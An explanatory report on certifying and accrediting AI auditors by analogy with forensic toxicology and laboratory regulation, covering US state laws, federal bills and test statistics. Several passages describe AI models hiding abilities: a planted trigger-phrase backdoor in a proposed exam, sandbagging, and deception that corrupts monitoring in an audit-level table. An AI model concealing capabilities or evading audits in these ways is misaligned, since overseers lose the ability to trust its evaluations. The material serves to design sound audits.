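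Wecht thought that any lawyer just out of law school could have exposed Bartos on the witness stand. He was probably right, though she never tried to testify. Hayne would have been harder to expose, because he had genuine certificates and long experience alongside the weak credential, and few people would think to ask about each separately. Some of the later pressure on ACFEI came from inside. Bartos (2014), in *Shake-Up Inside Forensic Credentialing Organization*, reported that after ACFEI quietly put its accounting division up for sale, the division's whole advisory board resigned.

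### Compulsory licences in Texas

Since 2019, Texas has required analysts in the main crime-laboratory disciplines to hold a state licence, rather than letting them choose their own credential. Under the law, reproduced in Justia's *2024 Texas Statutes* (2024), the Texas Forensic Science Commission must set requirements for education, coursework, an examination and proficiency testing. The coursework must cover ethics and courtroom testimony. The commission may accept a national certificate in place of its examination if the content is substantially equivalent, so a certificate from a body like ACFEI would not be enough.

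The Texas Forensic Science Commission also ties the person to an organisation. To sit the examination in toxicology, seized drugs, firearms or certain other fields, a candidate must work for an accredited laboratory or be close to graduating from university. The laboratory then signs a form confirming the analyst's proficiency tests. This is practical, but it relies on an employer to vouch for its own staff. Licences last two years, and renewal requires continuing education, according to the Commission's *CFE and Renewal*.

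The main difference between licensing and certification is that an expert who loses a licence has to stop practising, as an analyst in Texas would. A toxicologist who loses a voluntary certificate can keep testing blood if the employer allows it.

### Whether certified examiners make fewer errors

Little evidence supports either system. To find out whether certification improves accuracy, researchers would have to give certified and uncertified examiners the same cases with known answers and compare their mistakes. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because careful people may be more likely to seek certification and good laboratories more likely to pay for it. Where a licence is compulsory, there would be no unlicensed examiners to compare.

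Medicine offers somewhat better evidence. *Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes* (Sharp et al., 2002) reviewed 13 papers that compared certified doctors with others. Of 33 findings, 16 favoured the certified doctors, three favoured the others and 14 showed no difference. This is modest support at best, and treating patients differs from deciding how someone died. The case for certifying forensic examiners therefore rests mostly on the more basic argument that certification screens out people with no relevant training and gives others somewhere to complain about an examiner. An AI auditing credential could do both even if no one had shown that it makes audits more accurate.

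### What today's AI credentials examine

Several credentials already have "AI" and "audit" or "governance" in their titles. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates, who must already hold a recognised audit qualification, answer 90 multiple-choice questions about AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. They should know what evidence to request about a model's performance, but they don't have to produce any themselves.

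The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate for AI governance professionals. Its examination, also multiple choice, covers how AI systems work, which laws and standards apply to them, and how an organisation should oversee their development and use. Candidates need no previous experience, and someone who knows when a company should test its model could pass without being able to carry out the test.

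Several training companies issue their own ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certificates. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. Candidates typically take a five-day course and an examination on planning and leading an audit against the standard. Some issuers also require years of work and hundreds of hours of auditing before they grant the full title, but this practical experience is in auditing organisations rather than AI systems.

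None of the three requires a candidate to test a model. The ACFEI examination was similar, in that it mostly covered the rules surrounding expert work and hardly covered the work itself. The resemblance is limited, because ISACA checks for an existing qualification and none of these bodies claims to certify model evaluators. A customer may still take the title to mean that the holder is a certified model evaluator, much as a juror might hear "board certified" and not ask which board.

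This also explains an apparent contradiction in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper said in November that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist, yet it proposes a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential modelled on the IAPP certificate. The claim that none exist is right about evaluators, but people who audit governance can already choose from several certificates.

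The IAPP certificate has a drawback as a model because a multiple-choice examination cannot show that someone can run an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore add proficiency tests, some hidden in ordinary work. They want evaluators to demonstrate that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. They would also have an outside body accredit the certifier, and make an organisation's approval depend on its staff holding current certificates.

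### Plans for a profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for a more detailed structure, an accreditation programme with levels. Everyone would start with a foundation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then add endorsements in areas such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity. People without the credential could still do limited jobs on an audit, such as technical analysis, and learn from them. An oversight body could withdraw credentials from auditors who broke the rules.

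The endorsements would show clients which kind of work a person was qualified to do, which the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves unclear. The toxicology board's rule that holders must disclose their level would work well with the endorsements. Letting uncredentialed people do limited work is sensible, since a strict rule would exclude most of the academics whom Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit.

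The proposal does not say who would examine the first candidates. Every new board has to start with some examiners who have not been examined themselves, but pathologists could at least choose colleagues who had handled thousands of cases. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. The first examiners would probably come from the same group, and they could easily write an examination that rewarded their own methods and view of which risks matter.

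The British government has been more cautious. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, treats certification of individuals as a later step. The government first wants a group of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a description of the skills the work requires. The forensic specialties developed in the same order, with agreement on the required knowledge coming before the examination. The plan does not seem to have produced a recognised credential for evaluators by November 2026, judging by Kalkar and colleagues' statement that none exists, though their paper is mainly about the United States. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

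### A practical examination for model evaluators

Certifiers can test candidates before the field agrees on every method, because they can already create some cases whose answers they know. In a two-day practical exam, for example, each candidate could receive a computer with no internet access and a small AI model that the examiners have altered.

The candidate has to check a developer's claim that the model can solve no more than 20% of a set of hacking exercises. With ordinary prompts it solves 10%, so the claim appears to hold. But the examiners have trained the model to fail unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, and with the phrase it solves 70%. A good candidate would keep testing, for example by briefly retraining the model on a few solved exercises, which can bring back an ability hidden in this way. The examiners would have confirmed beforehand that retraining works on this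 model. The candidate passes by finding that the claim is false, with or without discovering the phrase.

On the second day, the candidate receives three closed case files but has no access to any model. Each file concerns a developer's claim that its safeguards let through fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. The candidate must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is inconclusive. According to the files, the testers drew the requests at random from a large, realistic collection.

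| Requests tested | Requests that got through | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | Supports the claim |
| 100 | 8 | Contradicts the claim |
| 100 | 0 | No conclusion |

The last file is the hard one because 100 requests are too few to support the claim, even with a perfect score. If the safeguards let through 2% of requests, twice the claimed limit, the chance of blocking 100 in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so a failing system could easily have produced this result. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 requests with no failures establish only that the true rate is below about 3%. The developer would need 299 without a failure to get below 1%. With 600, the limit falls to about 0.5%, which is why the first file supports the claim. Eight failures in 100 would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 1% or less.

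To answer the last file fully, a candidate would write that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim and ask for at least 199 more requests. Concluding that the safeguards had failed would be as wrong as approving them. The other two files catch people who answer "no conclusion" whenever they feel unsure. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right, so the examiners should give most of the marks for the reasoning. They should also set the marking scheme in advance and mark without seeing candidates' names.

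Passing would show that a candidate can find hidden abilities of the kinds examiners know how to plant in a small model. Frontier models may have hidden abilities of kinds nobody has thought to plant, and a candidate with full marks could still miss them. The tasks would also go out of date as models changed and past candidates told others about them. Toxicologists renew their certification every five years, which would be far too long for AI auditors, and even the two-year term of IAPP's privacy certificate might be too long.

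## Approving and supervising the organisations that audit

A certificate for a toxicologist or an AI auditor covers only that person, not the instruments they use, the manager who sets their workload or the colleague who checks their reports. Forensic laboratories use accreditation to cover these. A federal census found that 88% of America's publicly funded crime laboratories were accredited in 2014.

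### How a forensic laboratory gains and loses accreditation

The usual standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers any laboratory that does testing or calibration. Most American crime laboratories seek accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private nonprofit, and British ones from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Both bodies have signed the international agreement under which accreditors evaluate one another.

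After reading the laboratory's written procedures, the accreditor sends a lead assessor and specialists in the laboratory's disciplines. They pick finished cases and follow each from the arrival of the evidence to the final report. They also watch analysts at work and check training records, calibrations and how the laboratory handled past mistakes.

Two of the requirements concern accuracy directly. The laboratory must have evidence that its methods suit their purpose, and must validate any method it has invented or changed. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, usually by taking proficiency tests.

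An accredited laboratory receives a scope of accreditation, which lists the kinds of item it may test under that accreditation, what it may look for and which techniques it may use.

When assessors find a breach, the laboratory has to identify the cause and fix the problem by a deadline. The accreditor checks on the laboratory about once a year and fully reassesses it about every four years. For a serious or persistent breach, the accreditor can suspend accreditation for one discipline or the whole laboratory, and eventually withdraw it. The accreditor cannot close a laboratory, but suspension can have nearly the same effect where the police, the courts or a statute require accredited work.

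### The drug laboratory in Massachusetts

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs at the Hinton laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. She often identified samples by looking at them instead of testing them, and when a later test contradicted her, she sometimes added a drug to the sample to make it match her original result. She also forged colleagues' initials and claimed a master's degree she did not have.

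Her colleagues noticed that she reported several times as many results as they did and that they rarely saw her at a microscope. They told supervisors, who did little. In June 2011 the laboratory discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence store without signing them out, but the state health department, which ran the laboratory, did not tell prosecutors until the next year. The state police took over in July 2012, and Dookhan confessed to detectives that August. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that had relied on her work.

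The Hinton laboratory was not accredited, though people often cite the Dookhan case as a failure of accreditation. An accreditor would probably have objected to the laboratory's careless control of evidence and might have asked to see Dookhan's degree. It is less clear whether an accreditor would have caught her inventing results, because her files looked complete and she could have taken more care with any proficiency test she recognised.

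A case in New York suggests that accreditation reviews might take years to uncover misconduct. During a review in 2008, the State Police laboratory found that Garry Veeder, who examined fibres, had been skipping a required test and making up the data for about 15 years. Earlier reviews had missed this.

### The laboratory in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia's Department of Forensic Sciences was accredited, so it is a better test. Its firearms examiners reported that cartridge cases from two killings in 2015 came from the same gun. Prosecutors later hired outside examiners, who concluded that there were two guns.

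The prosecutors then commissioned an expert panel to investigate. In 2021 the panel reported that the laboratory's own examiners had looked again and agreed that the guns were different. It also reported that managers had then intervened and the laboratory had called the comparison inconclusive. That April, ANAB suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation, citing evidence that the laboratory had concealed information from assessors. ANAB later withdrew the accreditation. The laboratory had to send casework elsewhere and did not regain accreditation in any discipline until the end of 2023.

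In this case ANAB imposed the penalty, but outside examiners found the problem. ANAB's assessors depended on documents and explanations from the people they were assessing, while the outside examiners looked at the cartridge cases themselves, which the managers could not alter. That examination happened only because the prosecutors, who had every reason to want a match, chose to pay for a second opinion.

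### England's Forensic Science Regulator

ANAB could punish the Washington laboratory because it wanted accreditation, but ANAB had no power over the Boston laboratory. England and Wales have solved this problem by giving a public official powers over anyone who does the work.

The office of Forensic Science Regulator dates from 2007, but at first the regulator could only publish standards and urge people to follow them. In 2017 police announced that staff at Randox Testing Services, an accredited toxicology laboratory in Manchester, appeared to have manipulated data, which cast doubt on more than 10,000 tests. Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021.

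The regulator publishes a code of practice under the Act. The code took effect in October 2023 and requires UKAS accreditation for many kinds of forensic work. If someone's work creates a substantial risk of harming an investigation or the course of justice, the regulator can demand documents and order the person to stop until they have fixed the problem. The person can appeal to a tribunal. Courts may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically rule out the evidence.

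This system is stronger than accreditation alone, but it relies on the same assessors to find most faults. It is also slow. Many police units still lacked accreditation when the code took effect, and the regulator could hardly have stopped all of them at once.

### Why a management certificate is weak evidence about a model

AI companies can already be certified through a chain that looks much like the forensic one, with an accreditor checking the certifier that checks the company. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, including how competent their auditors must be. Anthropic received its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, which ANAB accredits.

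The certifier carries out a governance audit, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for a model. A company can therefore pass if its records show that the safety team tested every model for the ability to help with biological weapons and signed the forms, even if the test would miss that ability or its threshold is far too lax. The certificate also lasts three years, during which the company may release many models that the certifier has never seen.

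Assessors who accredit a laboratory look for evidence that its test results are right. An AI evaluator could in principle seek ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for a particular test, and the accreditor would then ask for validation studies and comparisons with other evaluators. Few evaluators could supply these because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, there are no standards or institutions yet for establishing whether methods are valid.

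AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to checking what a system does because its audits include quarterly technical tests. AIUC, the company behind it, decides which firms may audit against it, and Schellman was the first. AIUC's involvement in insuring AI agents gives it a reason to want accurate audits, but no outside body has to approve its choice of auditors.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

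Illinois is the only state with a law requiring audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

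The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. No public body approves the auditor first. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A firm could meet the experience requirement by having hired such experts, even if it had never completed an accurate audit.

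The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The financial auditing profession has written such standards down, but nobody has done so for frontier models, so the phrase may come to mean whatever the first few auditors do.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require auditors to read these materials on its premises, and may forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These precautions against theft are understandable, but they could leave the auditor with too few records for anyone else to check its work. The clause also does not mention access to the models themselves.

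The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Naming the auditors and methods lets critics compare one year's audit with the next, or one firm's with another's.

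How far the auditor must look into the models depends on a clause in the section under audit that forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has written that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a careful auditor would want evidence that this is true, which could require testing the model. But the law excuses statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could rely on this exception to check only that the developer had some basis for what it wrote, which would be much cheaper.

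MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* pointed out that the 2028 start gave auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, and at the end of 2026 they have a year left.

### Designation and registration in California

California will approve auditors without requiring any developer to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, lets the state designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a public authority has approved to assess AI systems independently of their developers. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria.

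The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that take account of misrepresentation, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Repeated wrong findings would arguably count as such conduct, though the law does not mention them.

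Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance. It does not have to report what it found or whether later events proved it wrong, so legislators may not learn from these reports how accurate IVOs are.

Under an early version of the law, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. In the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. The final rule is better, because the earlier legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier.

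As late as July, the bill would also have set up a state commission to write safety standards. That version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have required an IVO to be able to verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. The final law requires only that an IVO be able to assess the risks. This requirement is less demanding but more realistic, since no known method can guarantee how risky a changing system will be in future.

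A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. This makes registration a licence, although no one examines applicants or inspects their work before they start. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of what a model can do may fall outside this definition.

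CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires registered auditors to list any certifications or accreditations they hold and file a standard operating procedure. They must keep their evidence for ten years and disclose in their reports what they could not examine. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

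Licensed accountants are exempt from several of these rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which require competence. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The board will have to judge whether an accountant tested an AI safeguard properly, and it has little obvious expertise in testing such safeguards.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards requiring audits and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Her timing may be optimistic for California, where neither the criteria nor the register has to exist before 2028.

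### Connecticut's pilot and the bills in Congress

Connecticut is trying the idea in a pilot programme. Under HB 5222, its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for the pilot, and a policy institute will evaluate it and make recommendations, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Taking part is voluntary and the state sets the safety standards, according to a press release from Fathom, which promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813. Kalkar and colleagues add that companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The planned evaluation is the pilot's best feature, provided the institute checks whether verified products cause less harm, not just whether companies liked the process.

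Two other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the attorney general license organisations that are independent of the AI industry and have sufficiently rigorous methods. The attorney general could withdraw a licence if the organisation's methods became obsolete.

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license and oversee IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, IVOs would audit developers twice a year and would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity would protect honest auditors from vengeful clients, but it would also shield careless auditors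 from liability. The draft would also block some state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The two representatives followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under this bill, an under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Very large developers would need an assessment every six months.

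The bill's most useful idea is to divide the work between two kinds of organisation. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that an IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, and a separate auditor would certify that the company does follow it. Under the White House accord, a weak control could pass if it worked as its developer intended, but an IVO could reject that control as inadequate. The split would also let accounting firms check compliance while people who understand AI models judge adequacy.

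### Grading how deep an audit goes

Readers of an audit report also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this, and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
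| 2 | At least several months; partial access to model internals, test logs and staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment |
| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections, checks on hardware and several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

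At Level 1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says it has built. The auditor could reach a correct, favourable finding about the main product without examining a riskier model that only employees use. At Level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging and confirms that the audited model is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought Level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year but Level 4 was not yet feasible.

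The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a three-week review as a thorough investigation, and Illinois could usefully have required auditors to state a level. However, the levels measure access and effort, not accuracy, and a laboratory with unlimited time and full access to the evidence can still follow a bad method. Brundage and colleagues write that a Level 3 conclusion would be "highly likely to be true", which is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet counted how often such conclusions are right.

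### Inspecting the auditors

AI auditing lacks the kind of inspector that financial auditing has. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after auditors had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding its debts. The board registers firms that audit public companies, and its inspectors choose some of their audits, read the working papers and question the staff. In 2023 the inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits inspected. The board picks risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the inspections still show that established firms can produce a lot of poor work.

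Board employees leaked confidential inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG, and some KPMG partners used them to improve the files that inspectors were about to read. An inspection is much less useful when the firm knows in advance which files will be checked. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession, to limit capture. Kalkar and colleagues would have their oversight body inspect some audits chosen at random, along with especially important ones and those that drew credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. They would also limit each designation to defined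 categories of work, much like a laboratory's scope of accreditation, so that an IVO approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess hacking tools.

Reading files is not enough, as the Washington laboratory showed. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, which is close to what the prosecutors' examiners did with the cartridge cases. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, along with its settings and safeguards, for others to test later, whereas a laboratory may use up a blood sample. The Illinois law requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but its audit provisions do not require them to keep the version of the model that the auditor examined.

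### What auditors have to prove

The enacted laws ask for much less evidence of accuracy than the laboratory standard does.

| Standard or law | Who approves the organisation | What it must show | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | An accreditor, after an inspection | Competent staff, sound equipment, good records | Validated methods and comparisons with other laboratories |
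| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Competence, including experience of engaging experts | None specified |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, on application | Qualifications, expertise and proposed methods | None specified |
| California AB 1405 | A state agency, on registration | Any certifications held and an operating procedure | The basis for any claims the auditor makes about accuracy |

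AB 1405 comes closest to requiring evidence of an auditor's accuracy. An auditor that claims to find 90% of hidden abilities, for example, would have to describe its basis for the claim, and the public could read the description, except for any trade secrets. But an auditor that makes no such claim would have nothing to describe, so the rule burdens only auditors that try to measure their accuracy. The FRONTIER Act could go further because it would let the Department of Commerce set the licensing criteria.

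Kalkar and colleagues argue that a designating body should start by assessing what it can already verify, such as technical knowledge and quality management, and require validated methods as these emerge. Otherwise there might be no one to designate. They are right that a high pass mark for accuracy would be premature, but an agency can ask for a record of accuracy without setting a pass mark. California could ask each applicant to examine ten models in which the agency had planted hidden abilities, and publish how many the applicant found. Clients would learn more from that result, even if it were only three out of ten, than from a list of the staff's degrees.

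California would not need a new law to do this. SB 813 leaves the application requirements to the agency, and AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards of competence. The criteria are due by 1 January 2028. Compulsory audits begin in Illinois the same day, so the first auditors there may well start work before any state has designated an IVO under rules like California's.

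## Showing that a test measures what it claims

Before California can designate an auditor, someone at the state agency will have to review the auditor's proposed methods and decide whether they work. Forensic toxicologists have a written standard for such decisions, ANSI/ASB Standard 036, which sets out the minimum experiments a laboratory must run before it uses a method on blood, urine or tissue. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires suitable methods. *Accredited Forensics Laboratories Are Not Properly Validating and Controlling Their Blood Alcohol*, a commentary in LCGC, a trade magazine for analytical chemists, calls that standard "quite vague" about how to show that a method is suitable.

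### How a toxicology laboratory validates a method

*Standard Practices for Method Validation in Forensic Toxicology* (2019), the current edition from the AAFS Standards Board, requires the laboratory to first write a plan that lists the experiments and the results it will accept. The laboratory then adds known amounts of the drug to drug-free blood and tests these samples as if they were casework. The added drug should come from a different supplier or batch than the drug used to set up the instrument. Otherwise a mislabelled bottle would cause the same error in the setup and the samples, and nobody would notice.

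In the standard's worked example, a laboratory wants to measure a new opiate, "Drug X", at concentrations from 10 to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) of blood.

Bias is how far a method reads too high or too low on average. The laboratory prepares low, medium and high samples and measures each three times in five separate runs. In the example, samples containing 400 ng/mL gave an average reading of 437, so the bias was 37/400, or about 9%. The standard allows a bias of up to 20% in either direction for most drugs and calls for 10% or less for alcohol. Even 10% can matter near a legal limit. A method that read 10% too high would report a driver's true blood alcohol of 0.075% as 0.0825%, above the usual American limit of 0.08%.

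A method can be right on average and still scatter too much for a single reading to be reliable. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and toxicologists express it as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example, 15 readings of a 30 ng/mL sample range from 24 to 35 ng/mL, and their standard deviation is about 10% of the mean, below the limit of 20%. The laboratory checks scatter both within and between runs, because an instrument may give consistent readings all morning and different ones the next day.

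The instrument measures the strength of a signal, so the laboratory needs a calibration model, a formula that converts signal into concentration. To build one, the laboratory measures at least six known concentrations five times each and fits a line through the results. In the example, the signal flattened at the top of the range from 10 to 2,000 ng/mL, so a straight line would have understated the highest concentrations, even though it seemed to fit almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99. The laboratory therefore stopped at 1,000 ng/mL. Under the standard, analysts may not judge a model by its correlation alone, or switch models later to make a batch pass after it has failed its quality checks.

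At very low concentrations, the drug's signal is lost in background noise. To avoid reporting noise as a drug, the laboratory needs a limit of detection, which is the lowest concentration it can reliably distinguish from drug-free blood. The example's laboratory estimated this limit by fitting five calibration lines and calculating the standard deviation of their intercepts (the signal at zero concentration). It multiplied this by 3.3 and divided by the average slope, giving 3.3 × 0.01054 / 0.003949 = 8.8 ng/mL. The lower limit of quantitation, the lowest concentration the method can measure with acceptable bias and precision, was 10 ng/mL. At 9 ng/mL, the laboratory could report that the drug was present but should not report a concentration.

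Interference happens when another substance affects the drug's signal or produces one like it. To check for it, the laboratory tests drug-free blood from at least ten sources if possible, along with other drugs it often sees in casework. The AAFS Standards Board acknowledges that this check may miss less common interferences. If 5% of people had an interfering substance in their blood, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten random donors would have it (0.95 to the power of 10). Something in the blood can also weaken the drug's signal, so that the laboratory underestimates the amount of drug or misses it. Chemists measure this effect, called ionisation suppression, by adding the same amount of drug to processed blood and to a clean solution and comparing the signals.

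The laboratory also checks for carryover, where traces of one sample remain in the instrument and appear in the next. It runs a drug-free sample immediately after a very strong one and looks for any signal. Without this check, a sober driver could test positive because their blood was tested after an addict's.

Changing a validated method can invalidate it. If a laboratory changes the solvent, instrument or software, it must work out which validation results the change could affect and repeat those experiments.

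Many laboratories apparently fall short of this. LCGC's *Full Method Validation Is Still a Glaring Deficiency in Many Forensics Laboratories* says that some provide case documents with no sign of validation, and others provide documents that show too little rigour. This is a critic's opinion rather than a survey, but partial adoption is easy to find. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists a Texas laboratory that has followed Standard 036 only in part since March 2024. The clauses it has not yet implemented or considers inapplicable include those on bias, precision and calibration.

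### Why a positive screen needs a different second test

Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 samples, of which 200 contain a drug. The test has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning it flags 99% of the samples with the drug, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of those without. It flags 198 of the 200 samples with the drug, but it also flags 490 of the other 9,800, which are false positives. Only 198 of the 688 flagged samples, or 29%, contain the drug.

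The laboratory then runs a confirming test on the 688. If this test also has a sensitivity of 99% but a false positive rate of 0.1%, a much smaller share of the positive results will be false.

| Result | Samples with the drug | Samples without it | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the screen | 198 | 490 | 29% |
| Positive on both tests | about 196 | about 0.5 | more than 99% |

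This calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, so that a sample that gives a false positive on the screen is no more likely than any other to give one on the confirming test. Repeating the screen would not make the errors independent, because a cold medicine that bound to the antibodies once would probably do so again. Standard 036 therefore requires a confirming method to use a different chemical principle. If even 10% of the 490 false positives came from a substance that caused false positives on both tests, about 49 would be confirmed, and one in five of the laboratory's confirmed positives would be wrong.

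Confirmation cannot catch the drugs that the screen missed, because the laboratory sends only positives to the second test. The second test misses two more, bringing the total to about four of the 200. This is a reasonable trade when a false positive could send an innocent person to prison.

For an AI auditor looking for dangerous abilities, a false negative is usually the worse mistake, so negative results most need confirming. If two independent tests each miss 20% of dangerous models, only 4% will get past both. However, asking a model the same questions in different words only repeats the first test. A better second test would use a different method, such as briefly retraining the model. Nobody has measured how independent such methods are, and a model that hid an ability well enough might pass both tests.

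### Repeating an AI evaluation

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the result. An evaluator should therefore run each task several times with several wordings, and report how much the scores vary across runs and across wordings.

The choice of tasks adds another uncertainty. The hypothetical model completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks, and its developer had promised extra safeguards above 50. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking that matters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%, so the model is probably over the threshold. If the score were 57, the interval would start at about 47%, and the auditor could not be confident whether the model was over the threshold.

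Comparing two models takes more tasks than people tend to expect. Suppose a new model can really solve 60% of such tasks and the old one 50%. With a separate set of 100 tasks for each model, the evaluator would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 400 tasks per model, though giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number. A report that an update brought "no significant increase" in a dangerous ability therefore means little unless it also gives the smallest increase the test could have detected.

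NIST has published a statistical approach to these problems (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and to estimate how difficult each question is. NIST illustrated the approach with results from 22 frontier AI models on three common benchmarks, and reported that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Toxicologists similarly separate scatter within runs from scatter between them. But a narrow interval around a score does not show that the benchmark tests the right thing.

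### What 300 runs without a failure can show

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. This rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, since a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 4.9% chance of refusing all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300). The rate could still be just under 1%, and a service that received a million such requests would then comply with nearly 10,000 of them.

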